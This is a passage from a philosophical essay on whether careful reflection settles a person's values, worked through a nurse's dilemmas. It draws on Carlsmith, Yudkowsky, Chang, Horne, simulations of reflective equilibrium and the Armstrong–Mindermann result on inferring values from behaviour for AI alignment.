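Paul suggests that Ruth could base her choice on whether she wants to find out who she would become, which is something she can care about before she goes. But this makes the choice depend heavily on curiosity, and she might reasonably care more about her friends than about discovering a new self.

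The philosopher Agnes Callard questions whether the change has to be so abrupt. Ammann summarises her account of aspiration, in which people work towards a value they can so far only glimpse. Someone who can't yet enjoy haute cuisine may keep trying it because they sense there is something to enjoy. Ruth might likewise visit the parish for a few summers out of a vague wish to belong somewhere. On this view, her old self helps make the new one, which makes the change more her own. But the same wish might have led her to a choir or a political party instead, where she would have learned to value different things.

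Richard Pettigrew accepts that the selves disagree and proposes a way to decide anyway. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that a person should score each possible life by a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves in that life would value it. Leave past selves aside, and suppose that the present Ruth gives life in the parish 3 out of 10, while the Ruth who had lived there would give it 9. Both the present Ruth and the Ruth who stayed would give life at home 7. If the present self has weight *w* and the future self has weight 1 − *w*, then

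life in the parish scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*, and

life at home scores 7*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7.

Ruth should go if 9 − 6*w* is more than 7, which is true when *w* is less than a third. At equal weights, the parish scores 6, so she should stay.

The method needs a common scale, so that a 9 from the Ruth in the parish means as much as a 9 from the Ruth of today. It is hard to say what would make their scores comparable when their standards are so different. Ruth also has to decide how much weight to give her future self, and that decision itself depends on her values. At forty-four she might give her present self half the weight and stay at home. After ten years in the parish, she might think a quarter would have been enough.

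## Work out where careful reflection would lead

Ruth today and Ruth after ten years in the parish judge by different standards, so neither seems the right person to choose between their lives. We could imagine a Ruth who knows what both lives are like, has heard the best arguments and has had plenty of time to think. Perhaps the real Ruth's values are the ones this imagined Ruth would arrive at.

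An idealisation procedure is a specified way of improving a person's information and reflection to find out what they would then value. Their extrapolated volition, a term from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, is what they would want after the improvement. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a strong version of the idea, in which something is valuable for a person because they would value it after such a procedure. On this version, the improved Ruth's conclusions determine what is valuable for Ruth, rather than only being good evidence of it.

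The idea is attractive because people can be wrong about what they want. In Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no feelings, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. If he pictured those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Harriet wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want it.

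Only Alfred has his facts wrong. Denny already knows what the money could do, and Harriet has two conflicting desires, so any procedure that gives her a definite answer has to favor one desire over the other.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky allowed that extrapolating a person's volition might not always produce a clear result. He proposed three rough measures of how unclear the result might be, and expected to replace them with something better.

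Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Your volition has spread if, for example, you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that are random, unknown or too hard to compute. It has no spread if you are certain to want one or certain not to.

A person's volition is muddled when it contradicts itself, as when someone would turn down a banana if they had one but complain indignantly if they didn't.

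Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

In Yudkowsky's example of medium distance, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting people whom Steve hurts. In fact, Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

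Taking account of a person's wish to be better can reduce the spread in what they might choose. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. It can also increase spread, because someone unsure what kind of person to become may have millions of other decisions that depend on the answer. The volition of Fred the hunter-gatherer also has spread, since his possible future selves would write different AIs. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to leave options open where humanity's course is unpredictable.

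Spread resembles underdetermination, but a verdict with little spread can still be underdetermined. If Ruth's father is already ill, she might have a 90% chance of ending up against artificial wombs, so the spread is small. Her verdict is still underdetermined, because two of her admissible histories would lead her to approve of them.

The reverse can happen too. A verdict might follow from Ruth's principles only by reasoning too long for anyone to complete. An observer could only guess at the verdict, so the spread would be large even if every history in which the reasoning was completed ended in the same verdict.

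### Why ask an improved self?

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that anyone who bases value on desire has a good reason to prefer improved desires to actual ones. Sobel sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009).

Enoch compares an idealisation procedure to looking after a watch. It makes sense to change a weak battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. But if the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and there would be no point in changing the battery. Similarly, if Ruth's desires determine what is good for her, they can't be wrong about it, and it is unclear why anyone should correct them.

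Defenders of the view can't simply go back to actual desires, because those give implausible answers. In Sobel's example, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they would make each other miserable. A defender might say that informed desires give better answers, but Enoch thinks this looks like rigging the procedure to match what the defender already believed was good. People do try to imagine their options fully before they trust their desires, but Enoch thinks this is because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his argument has less force against someone who openly proposes to revise how people ordinarily think about value.

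Sobel replies that the improvement corrects a person's picture of the options, and that there are independent facts about the options. Testers who want to find out which ice cream someone likes best have the person rinse their mouth between flavours and vary the order, so that a lingering taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They don't need to know beforehand which flavour should win. Similarly, a desire based on a false picture of a marriage is, in a sense, a desire for something other than that marriage. Enoch responds in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

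Sobel's reply works well for Alfred and his robot, and for Ruth's ignorance of parish life. It doesn't help Harriet, who may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and still have both desires. It also assumes that a person can sample the options without changing how they judge them. Sobel had pointed out in earlier work that nobody could accurately experience all of their possible first kisses, because after one, the rest would no longer be first kisses. A glass of water removes the taste of vanilla, but nothing similar would return Ruth to her old self after ten years in the parish.

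### Choosing a procedure

Carlsmith's argument starts with a robot called Clippy, whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote that goal in a particular place in its code. They can make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check in the same place that the goal hasn't changed. They don't need an idealisation procedure to discover what Clippy values, because they can read the goal in the code.

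Carlsmith assumes that people have no separate record of their values, though he allows that this is open to dispute. A person's beliefs, desires, habits and principles form a tangle, and the procedure is supposed to turn it into something as definite as Clippy's goal. So we can't choose a procedure by checking which one leaves Ruth's values unchanged. Yet some procedures are obviously wrong, such as having a brain surgeon rewire Ruth until she wants above all to eat bricks. We still need a reason to prefer one procedure to another.

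The most natural choice is to give her full information, because if she knew everything, she would have no reason to put off a decision in case she learned something new. But a being with that much information would hardly resemble her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This giant wants to fill the world with tiny mirror-like machines that reflect light in complicated patterns. The machines are probably not conscious, and the giant can describe their appeal only as something like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the giant calls that a ridiculous mistake.

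Carlsmith would agree with the giant if he became it, but that doesn't show that the giant is right about what Carlsmith values now. One could also add to an ant's mind until it knew everything, but few people would think the resulting being's opinions revealed what the ant really wanted.

Even if we trust such a being, full information may not lead to a single set of values. People have to learn things in some order, and what they learn early affects how they interpret what they learn later. Carlsmith describes someone who meets Suzy, a medical student who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. This person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes friends with libertarians. If they later read all the books they would have read without Suzy, they may still draw different conclusions than they would have if they had never met her.

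Facts also leave conflicts between values unresolved. Ruth may know exactly how a dying patient will react to the truth and to a kind lie, but she still has to decide how much honesty matters compared with comfort. Philosophers often add other improvements, such as empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm state of mind, but each addition needs a defence. Someone who says Ruth should decide when she is calm has already judged that what she feels in anger or grief should count for less.

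Letting Ruth choose the procedure herself may not help, because her views about how to reflect may be as unsettled as her views about artificial wombs. On some days she may trust careful argument, and on others what she feels at a patient's bedside. Telling her to settle this by the best method of reflection would be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them using the best rule. Carlsmith suggests that the method people favour might even depend on the weather, their breakfast or the order in which they read certain books.

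Suppose Ruth firmly prefers one method. Treating that preference as final would mean she can never be wrong about it, yet people do reconsider their methods. Ruth might endorse a strict way of testing her principles, find that it would make her give up her loyalty to her family, and decide that the method is at fault. It is also unclear why her views about reflection should overrule everything else she cares about, since even a wish about one's own desires, like Harriet's wish to be free of her cruel desire, is another desire.

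The remaining option is to use the procedure that Ruth would choose after ideal reflection, but this is circular, because we need to know what counts as ideal reflection before we can work out what she would choose. Far too many procedures would qualify if we accepted any that people would endorse after going through it. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may believe that the brainwashing showed them what really matters.

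Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith considers having ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and another ten spend a thousand years checking each step. There is no obvious reason to stop there, since a hundred copies might find a mistake that ten would miss, and other copies could check the checkers.

A commenter on the essay proposes taking small steps instead. The person makes an improvement that hardly anyone would dispute, and the slightly improved person then chooses the next one. Ruth could start by getting enough sleep and correcting her factual errors. This way, she wouldn't have to trust a giant mind straight away. However, the commenter accepts that even simple steps involve value judgements and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Two series of small steps can also start in the same place and end far apart.

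Carlsmith gives good reasons to doubt that any one procedure is uniquely correct. That alone doesn't make Ruth's values underdetermined, because all the reasonable procedures might lead her to the same verdicts. Similarly, the choice to measure a table in inches rather than centimetres is arbitrary, but it doesn't change the table's length.

### Telling insight from manipulation

It is similarly hard to decide which histories should count. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. Suppose Ruth, who thinks of herself as unselfish, learns that it would do the same to her. She might regard the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had given her a better understanding of life.

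His other example is a machine that produces intense bliss. People who use it often come to believe that time in the machine is the greatest good. The machine works on the brain's reward system, but so do travel, good food and falling in love. Its users may have discovered how valuable the experience is, or they may have become addicted and be glad of it.

Asking Ruth whether she approves doesn't settle such cases. If we ask her afterwards, she will approve of any manipulation that succeeded. If we ask her beforehand, she may refuse to hear a good argument because she dislikes where it leads. We also can't exclude the novel just because it produces egoists, since the grounds for excluding a history must be independent of the conclusion it leads to.

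One test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its message. If a speaker can convince people of anything, his success in convincing Ruth is little evidence for his view. This test casts some doubt on the chatbots that Lyu and colleagues used, since people came to lean towards rules or consequences depending on their chatbot's instructions. But Carlsmith points out that the test also counts against some ordinary attachments. Ruth loves her home town, and she would have loved a different one if she had grown up there. The test also can't identify every kind of manipulation, since the novel passes if its effect depends on its content.

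There may be no sharp line between insight and manipulation, but we can often do without one. Suppose we list the histories that almost everyone would accept, such as changing jobs, caring for a parent and hearing honest arguments from several sides. We then make a more lenient list by adding disputed histories, such as reading the novel. If Ruth would reach the same verdict after every history on the lenient list, she would also reach it after every history on the strict one. Adding histories can therefore shrink her stable core but never enlarge it.

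| Question for Ruth | Strict list | Lenient list | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong to hurt an animal for fun? | Always yes | Always yes | Settled on either list |
| Should she give up a weekend to look after a sick neighbour? | Always yes | No after the novel | Depends on whether the novel is admissible |
| Is an artificial womb all right for a woman who would rather not be pregnant? | Yes or no | Yes or no | Open on either list |

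Only the question about the neighbour depends on whether the novel is an acceptable influence. Caring for her father and working with premature babies lead Ruth to opposite verdicts on artificial wombs. Both are ordinary experiences, so the disagreement would remain even if we excluded every suspicious influence.

### When the order of arguments matters

Even honest arguments can lead the same person to different conclusions if they arrive in a different order. Carlsmith describes a man called Giovanni who finds three claims plausible:

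- **A:** It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- **B:** It is all right to buy a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- **C:** There is no morally relevant difference between these two cases.

Any two of these three claims can be true together, but all three can't. If letting the child drown is wrong and the cases don't differ in any way that matters, then buying the suit is wrong too.

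Suppose Ruth has never considered any of this. She hears the claims one at a time and accepts each one if it fits those she has already accepted. Whatever order she hears them in, she will accept the first two and reject the third, because the third never fits with both of the others.

| Order in which she hears them | Claims she keeps | Claim she rejects | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | A and B | C | The two cases differ in some way that matters |
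| A, C, B or C, A, B | A and C | B | Buying the suit is wrong |
| B, C, A or C, B, A | B and C | A | Letting the child drown is all right |

Each claim loses in two of the six orders. Ruth has heard the same claims by the end of every order, so giving her all the information doesn't determine her conclusion.

Real people are unlikely to follow this rule. Hardly anyone would decide that the child may drown just because they heard about the child last. People hold some claims more firmly than others. Suppose Ruth's confidence is 9 in A, 4 in B and 6 in C, and when the claims conflict she drops the one she is least confident in. She will reject B in all six orders. Giovanni would reject C, so his confidence levels must be different, but the order doesn't matter for him either.

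This works only if each claim has a fixed strength. In the boxcar experiments, even philosophers judged diverting the boxcar more harshly after considering pushing someone into its path. If thinking about the drowning child makes buying a suit seem worse, hearing A first may weaken B, and the order could matter again.

With more complicated conflicts, fixed strengths may not be enough. Suppose Ruth considers three rules for nurses:

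| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Keep a relative's secret, even from the patient | 3 |
| Always tell patients the whole truth | 2 |
| You may tell a frightened patient that an injection won't hurt | 1 |

The rule about telling the whole truth conflicts with each of the other rules, which are compatible with one another. If Ruth starts with that rule and then considers the injection, she rejects the small lie. When she later thinks about secrets, she gives up the rule about the whole truth. She ends up believing only that she should keep secrets, and she still rejects the small lie even though she has given up the rule that led her to reject it.

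If Ruth had thought about secrets first, she would have immediately rejected the rule about the whole truth. Nothing would then have counted against the small lie, so she would have accepted it. She can keep the order from affecting her conclusions by rechecking her reason for rejecting each claim. A very careful person might do that, but most people probably forget why they rejected many of the things they once considered.

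### Reflective equilibrium on a computer

Ruth would be trying to reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person has adjusted their judgements about cases and their general principles until they fit together. Critics have long objected that people could reach many different equilibria, but until recently nobody had described the process precisely enough to test this.

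Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into a computer model. The model contains a fixed set of sentences about some topic and the logical connections between them. A simulated person starts by accepting some of the sentences, which are their commitments, and looks for a theory, which is a set of principles that explains them. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory as

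score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness.

Account is how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness is how well the person keeps to their original commitments. The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1.

The program finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. It always stops because there are a finite number of possible combinations and no step lowers the score. So a simulated person can't keep changing their mind forever, though a real person might.

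The process can still lead to more than one result. In one example that Beisbart and colleagues tested, a person starts by accepting five judgements. One principle, P, implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and contradicts judgement 4. Another principle, Q, implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts judgement 2. The two principles fit the starting judgements equally well, and the program chooses between them at random.

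| | Judgement 1 | Judgement 2 | Judgement 3 | Judgement 4 | Judgement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| After settling on P | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject | No view |
| After settling on Q | No view | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |

The same starting judgements can therefore lead a person to opposite verdicts on judgements 2 and 4. If the person had rejected judgement 4 from the start, there would have been no tie, and P would always have been the best result.

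In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) ran a model of reflective equilibrium on 13,000 randomly generated topics of seven sentences each (plus their negations), with two random sets of starting commitments per topic. In 13,621 of the 26,000 runs, the process could reach a full equilibrium, meaning a state with the best possible score in which the theory implied all of the commitments and nothing else. In 10,440 of those runs (77%), it could reach only one full equilibrium. In the other 23%, the same starting commitments could lead to different full equilibria.

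Different starting points agreed much less often. On 2,444 topics, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but both led to the same one on only 648 of those topics (27%). With other weights in the scoring formula, 77% to 83% of single starting points had a unique result, and 15% to 34% of pairs agreed.

The 77% is more relevant to Ruth because it compares possible results for one person. But the comparison between starting points also matters, because if the order of two questions can change her answers, she may begin reflecting on Monday with slightly different commitments than she would have had on Thursday. These two sets would still be much more alike than Freivogel's random ones, and more similar starting points generally led to more similar results.

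Reflection also ruled out many outcomes. Freivogel took 30 topics and tried every possible set of starting commitments. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. In the larger experiment, the share of pairs of commitment sets that were logically compatible rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. However, 17% of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

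These simulations leave out most of what could make the order of arguments matter. The simulated person has every sentence and argument from the beginning, and the program compares all possible theories at once. Freivogel notes that random choices between tied options are the only source of path dependence in the model.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) instead simulates people who consider cases one at a time. Suppose someone believes that we should maximise average well-being and then hears an argument that eugenics would do so. If eugenics still seems wrong to them, they can ignore that intuition, put the case aside, change the principle, or change how strictly they apply it. Two people who have agreed about everything so far may choose differently, and each would be using the method correctly.

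Baumgaertner and Lassiter found it surprisingly hard to get a group of simulated people to converge on a few equilibria. They could diverge even when they had the same intuitions, the same starting principles or similar ways of handling conflicts. Two people who differ only in a few choices along the way are much like one person with two possible histories, so this result supports the idea that a single person's reflection can be path dependent.

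The simulations show that careful reflection can have several end points, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how often this happens for real people, because Freivogel's sentences have no content and the connections between them are random. He expects realistic topics to have more possible results, because they can easily involve more than a hundred sentences and so offer many more chances for ties. On the other hand, the model treats all of a person's commitments as equally firm. If Ruth held judgement 2 more firmly than judgement 4, that would probably break the tie in favour of P.

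### The hope that reflection converges

Some AI researchers expect good reflection to lead to much the same place wherever it starts. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), Nate Soares says he thinks that if a small group of AI developers gains great power over humanity's future, they should hand decisions about that future to a process that allows for moral growth. If they do this properly, it shouldn't matter who they are, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom wherever someone drops it. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own volition would give nearly the same result as extrapolating everybody's, perhaps because his improved self would choose to let everybody decide.

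A commenter on Soares's post replies that human values have many such bowls. There are also several ways to extrapolate even one person's values, and no neutral way to choose between them. The commenter compares this to train lines that share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate. Similarly, people whose principles agree about every familiar case can disagree about unfamiliar ones, and the familiar cases don't determine which answer is right. A single person may have been following several sets of principles at once without noticing.

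Another commenter defends Soares by distinguishing important questions from trivial ones. People may never agree on whether chocolate or vanilla ice cream is better, but they don't need to, since each can have their own. They are much more likely to agree that slavery is wrong. Human brains are very similar, and people's moral views have already converged a good deal. The commenter also thinks that better information would end many disagreements. A Catholic and a utilitarian want very different worlds, but the commenter believes that Catholicism is false and would not survive full reflection.

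A devout Catholic could make the same argument in reverse. Still, the defender is right that learning the facts could resolve some moral disputes. The convergence we have seen so far is weaker evidence, because people read the same books, hear one another's arguments and often want to fit in, so they might agree more over time even if each would have reached a different view alone.

Soares's guess about his own volition also concerns a choice of procedure. Many people might agree, after reflection, to let everybody have a say. We still wouldn't know what any one of them would conclude about artificial wombs, or whether they would have reached the same conclusion if the previous ten years had gone differently.

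Carlsmith thinks complete convergence is possible, but partial agreement among his possible improved selves may be enough for many purposes. They might disagree about a great deal, but few of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and it is hard to imagine any of them wanting to torture cats. He can conclude that devoting himself to either would be a mistake by the standards of practically all of them, without knowing which one is the right one to consult.

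In the example with principles P and Q, the person keeps judgement 3 whichever principle they settle on, so it belongs to their stable core even though the process has two end points. Ruth's verdict on hurting animals is similar. If every reasonable way of reflecting leads her to oppose it, we can say she is settled against it without finding the one correct way for her to reflect.

Partial agreement helps less with the questions people usually find difficult. Ruth's possible selves may all reject cruelty but split evenly over artificial wombs. Averaging their opinions or letting them vote would require a rule for how much each self counts, and they might disagree about that too. Carlsmith thinks a person in this position has to create an answer by choosing one.

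## Decide what kind of gap remains

Suppose every test leaves Ruth's verdict on artificial wombs open. Different histories lead her to different answers, and so do different reasonable ways of reflecting. Carlsmith would say she has to create an answer, but people who accept the same test results can describe her situation in three ways.

On the discovery reading, Ruth's values already contain an answer that she hasn't found yet, so she should look for more evidence. On the modelling reading, there is no answer until somebody chooses a way of describing Ruth as a person with values and errors, so she should ask how people are modelling her. On the commitment reading, there is no answer until Ruth commits herself to one, and her commitment makes it right for her, so she should make up her mind.

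### An answer she has not found

The essay about the diner who ate ant larvae treats feelings as evidence about values and discounts them according to ordinary probability. Suppose Ruth feels uneasy when she pictures a baby growing in a machine. Beforehand, she gave a 30% chance that her values were against artificial wombs and, independently, a 50% chance that she has an automatic unease about machines around babies. If either would certainly make her uneasy and nothing else would, the chance of unease was 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%. Now that she feels it, the chance that her values are against artificial wombs is 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or 46%.

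Then she remembers that incubators gave her the same feeling in her first week as a nurse. She does have the automatic unease, which would have been enough by itself, so the chance goes back to 30%.

This calculation assumes that the 30% is about a real fact. After readers objected, the essay was amended to say that people reason as though they had real values to learn about, which doesn't show that they have them. In the discussion, one author compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. The apple exists nowhere else, but viewers can still predict that a spot on it will be there in a minute. If half the screen turns blue, they conclude that the television is faulty, not that the apple has changed. Similarly, someone who stops enjoying singing while ill can blame the illness and conclude that they still value singing.

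A commenter replied that this person could just as well conclude that they value singing only when healthy. If there is only a picture, and no real apple to check it against, nothing determines whether the blue half is a fault or part of the show.

The writer answered that physics has similar cases. In the standard model of an ideal gas, someone who knew the velocity of every particle would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is a useful idea. That is true, but the remaining uncertainty about a gas is tiny. Ruth wanted to know whether she is for or against artificial wombs, and if all the evidence leaves her unsure, her question is still unanswered.

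Another commenter suggested splitting the question. The diner had no liking for escamoles before tasting them, but may have had a way of forming likes that would lead to the same result in nearly all normal circumstances. This is the most defensible version of the discovery reading, and it comes close to the definition of a stable core. It works for escamoles if the diner's histories agree. Ruth's histories don't agree about artificial wombs, so a defender has to say that at least one of them misled her. Perhaps nursing her father left her too exhausted to think clearly about other people's babies. But the defender needs evidence of this besides her verdict.

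### An answer that depends on the model

In *Goodhart*, the AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people have no "True Values", so we can only compare one set of inferred values with another.

To infer Ruth's values, an observer has to decide which of her conflicting statements to believe, which of her actions were mistakes, and how to extend her views to situations she has never faced. Suppose she drives to work although the train is safer. An observer who assumes that she wants above all to survive will conclude that driving is a mistake, while one who assumes that she knows what she is doing will conclude that she also cares about her time. Armstrong also thinks that inferring values requires such choices, and has proposed a method for constructing a person's utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options.

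One reader objected that Steiner's argument shows only that good models of people are hard to find, not that none is correct. Another said that if there were no fact about what a person wants overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with them, and so no alignment problem.

Steiner would judge an AI by people's own views about how it should model them. By that standard, an AI behaves badly if it interprets people, or settles disagreements between models of them, in ways they disapprove of. He admits this is circular, since those views also have to be inferred. The circularity does little harm when every sensible model leads to the same conclusion, as with Ruth's opposition to hurting animals for fun. It matters more for artificial wombs, because Ruth may be as unsettled about how an AI should interpret her as she is about the technology.

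*Ah Motiva 2*, a 2025 essay, gives a reason to doubt that we could avoid these choices by finding the value itself in Ruth's brain. It argues that a human value has many parts, and is not one piece of brain matter, one idea or one plan. Valuing a friend, for example, includes noticing them in the street, remembering them, and having skills and habits that work better when they are around.

The essay also describes values about how to decide things. A belief in parliamentary government includes a view about who should set the budget, but not about what the budget should be. Similarly, Ruth may have a settled view that pregnant women should decide about artificial wombs for themselves, but be undecided about whether their reasons are good.

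### An answer she makes

*Hard Choices*, by the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), begins with a choice of dessert. You taste a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still find that neither dessert is better. If so, the sorbet and the original pie were not equally good, because improving one of two equally good desserts would make it better than the other.

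Ignorance doesn't seem to explain this, because you have just tasted both desserts and the question is only how they taste to you. If the cream makes too little difference to notice, you can add more. Chang concludes that the desserts are "on a par", a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. The difference between two things is zero when they are equal, and has a size and favours one side when one is better. When they are on a par, there is a real difference that favours neither.

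The philosopher John Broome and others think that in hard choices it is indeterminate which option is better. Chang replies that hard choices would then be easy, because it would always be reasonable to settle them arbitrarily, but few people would choose a career by tossing a coin.

Chang's argument is strongest for familiar choices, such as between desserts. Ruth has never lived in a world with artificial wombs, so when neither answer seems better to her, she may not know enough. Chang says people can be sure enough for practical purposes that two options are on a par, just as they can be sure enough that they turned off the kitchen lights. That may be right for some career choices, but it is hard to be that sure about a technology nobody has grown used to.

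If two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can do more than pick one at random. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang (2009) argues that some reasons are given to us and others we create by an act of will. Chang intends this to explain why some people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang argues that a commitment to a partner itself creates a reason, whereas a promise gives you a reason because there is already a rule that people should keep promises.

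Suppose Ruth has two job offers that are on a par, one on a ward for premature babies and one in a hospice. If she commits herself to the hospice, she then has most reason to work there. She hasn't discovered that she was a hospice nurse all along, and she could have committed herself to the ward without making a mistake.

A commitment doesn't automatically put a verdict in her stable core. Before she commits, she chooses the hospice in some of her histories and the babies in others. After she commits, the verdict is settled only if no admissible history still open to her would lead her to give up the commitment.

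Callard's account of aspiration lies between discovery and commitment. The person who keeps trying haute cuisine doesn't love it yet, so they aren't discovering a love they already have. They also can't make it worth loving by deciding that it is. They expect their later self to be a better judge of whether they have learned to taste what is there. If Ruth aspires to belong to the parish, she can be wrong about what belonging involves in a way that Chang's committed nurse can't be wrong about having chosen the hospice.

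### Too many ideal selves

Horne's *Too many cooks* (2022) develops a version of the commitment reading for subjectivists, who think that what is good for a person depends on what that person wants, or would want with better information. Better information can narrow a person's options by removing desires that rest on mistakes, like Alfred's concern for his robot puppy, but it can also add options. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try one, and a person would love a great many possible lives if they knew about them.

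Horne's example is Greenie, who wants health, friendship and interesting work, and above all wants to protect the environment. A fully informed Greenie might be a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. She might also be an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and has close friends in the movement. Each of these ideal selves is consistent and well informed, and some would be horrified by the others.

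One could tell Greenie to follow the ideal self most like her present self. Horne objects that several may be equally like her, and that her present values are the ones that needed improving. Her ideal selves could vote instead. Carefully chosen voting rules might always produce a winner, but Greenie could hardly work out the result, and might feel no inclination to follow it.

Horne proposes that the actual Greenie should choose which ideal self to trust, much as a person appoints a trustee. Her ignorance was the original problem, but Horne sees nothing wrong with letting her decide, because each candidate has already corrected for it. If she chooses the biologist and later starts living like the banker, she isn't necessarily making a mistake. But the banker she now follows has to be an improved version of her present self, including her earlier choice and what she lost by it.

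The proposal works only if there is a fact about whom Greenie would choose. Horne acknowledges that if this choice were also indeterminate, the problem would remain. The experiments on question order make that a serious possibility. If Greenie met the eco-terrorist first, the banker might seem timid, and if she met the biologist first, the eco-terrorist might seem monstrous. In that case, imagining her choice would not settle the question, but actually choosing would, at least for a while, starting from the day she chose.

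### Write the gap down

A single utility function either ranks one option above the other or makes them equal, for every pair of options. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked, so representing them takes a set of utility functions. Option A ranks above option B only if every function in the set gives A the higher number. The two are equal only if every function gives them the same number.

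Suppose Ruth's two job offers are X, the ward for premature babies, and Y, the hospice. Improved X is the same ward with a shorter commute. Two functions describe how she might value them:

| | X | Y | Improved X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Second function | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Both functions rank improved X above X, so Ruth's preferences do too. The functions rank X and Y differently, and also improved X and Y, so her preferences rank neither pair. If X and Y were equal, anything better than X would also be better than Y. Improved X is better than X but not better than Y, so X and Y are not equal. Chang found the same pattern in the desserts.

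Averaging the two functions would hide the pattern. The averages are 7 for X, 7 for Y and 8 for improved X, so X and Y tie and the shorter commute puts improved X ahead. Averaging makes sense on the discovery reading if one of the functions is Ruth's real one and she thinks each is equally likely to be it, because improved X is then her best choice. If neither function is her real one, this reason for averaging doesn't apply.

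The average also depends on the scale. Doubling the second function's numbers doesn't change how it ranks the jobs, but the averages become 9 for X, 11 for Y and 10.5 for improved X, so the hospice has the highest average. The rule that every function must agree avoids this problem, because it uses only the order of the numbers within each function.

We could describe Ruth's stable core with a set of functions, one for each admissible history. A ranking belongs to the core only if she would hold it after every such history.

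The numbers don't show why a pair is unranked. The same two functions could represent two guesses about Ruth's real values, two models of her, or two jobs on a par. The numbers also leave out what the jobs mean to her. The second function gives the hospice an 8, but it doesn't show whether Ruth thinks of the work as mercy, duty or keeping faith with her father. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that preferences fail to capture the "thick semantic content" of human values.

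### Why more data on behaviour is not enough

An AI could watch Ruth for years and try to infer from her behaviour which function is hers, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't infer a person's values from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

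The difficulty is that behaviour depends on two unknowns. One is the person's reward function, which describes how much they value each action in each situation. The other is their planner, which is the way they turn those values into actions, including all their biases and mistakes. Suppose Ruth tells a dying patient the truth. At least three combinations fit:

| Value of telling the truth | Value of a kind lie | How she chooses | What she does |
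|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action she values most | Tells the truth |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action she values least | Tells the truth |
| 0 | 0 | Follows fixed habits, whatever she values | Tells the truth |

The second row works for any behaviour. If an observer reverses all of a person's values and also reverses how that person chooses, the two changes cancel out, just as −3 × −4 equals 3 × 4.

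The same trick works on the kidney choices. An observer could say that children and years of life add to a patient's score and that Ruth tends to choose the higher score, or that they subtract from it and that she tends to choose the lower one. Both descriptions give her exactly the same chance of choosing each patient, so asking her about another thousand pairs wouldn't help the observer decide between them.

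Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with some planner. An AI that has only behaviour to go on therefore can't guard against a large loss by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, its loss will be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits everything it has seen.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong gives the example of a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could distinguish this theory from general relativity, but we can ignore the angels because they add nothing.

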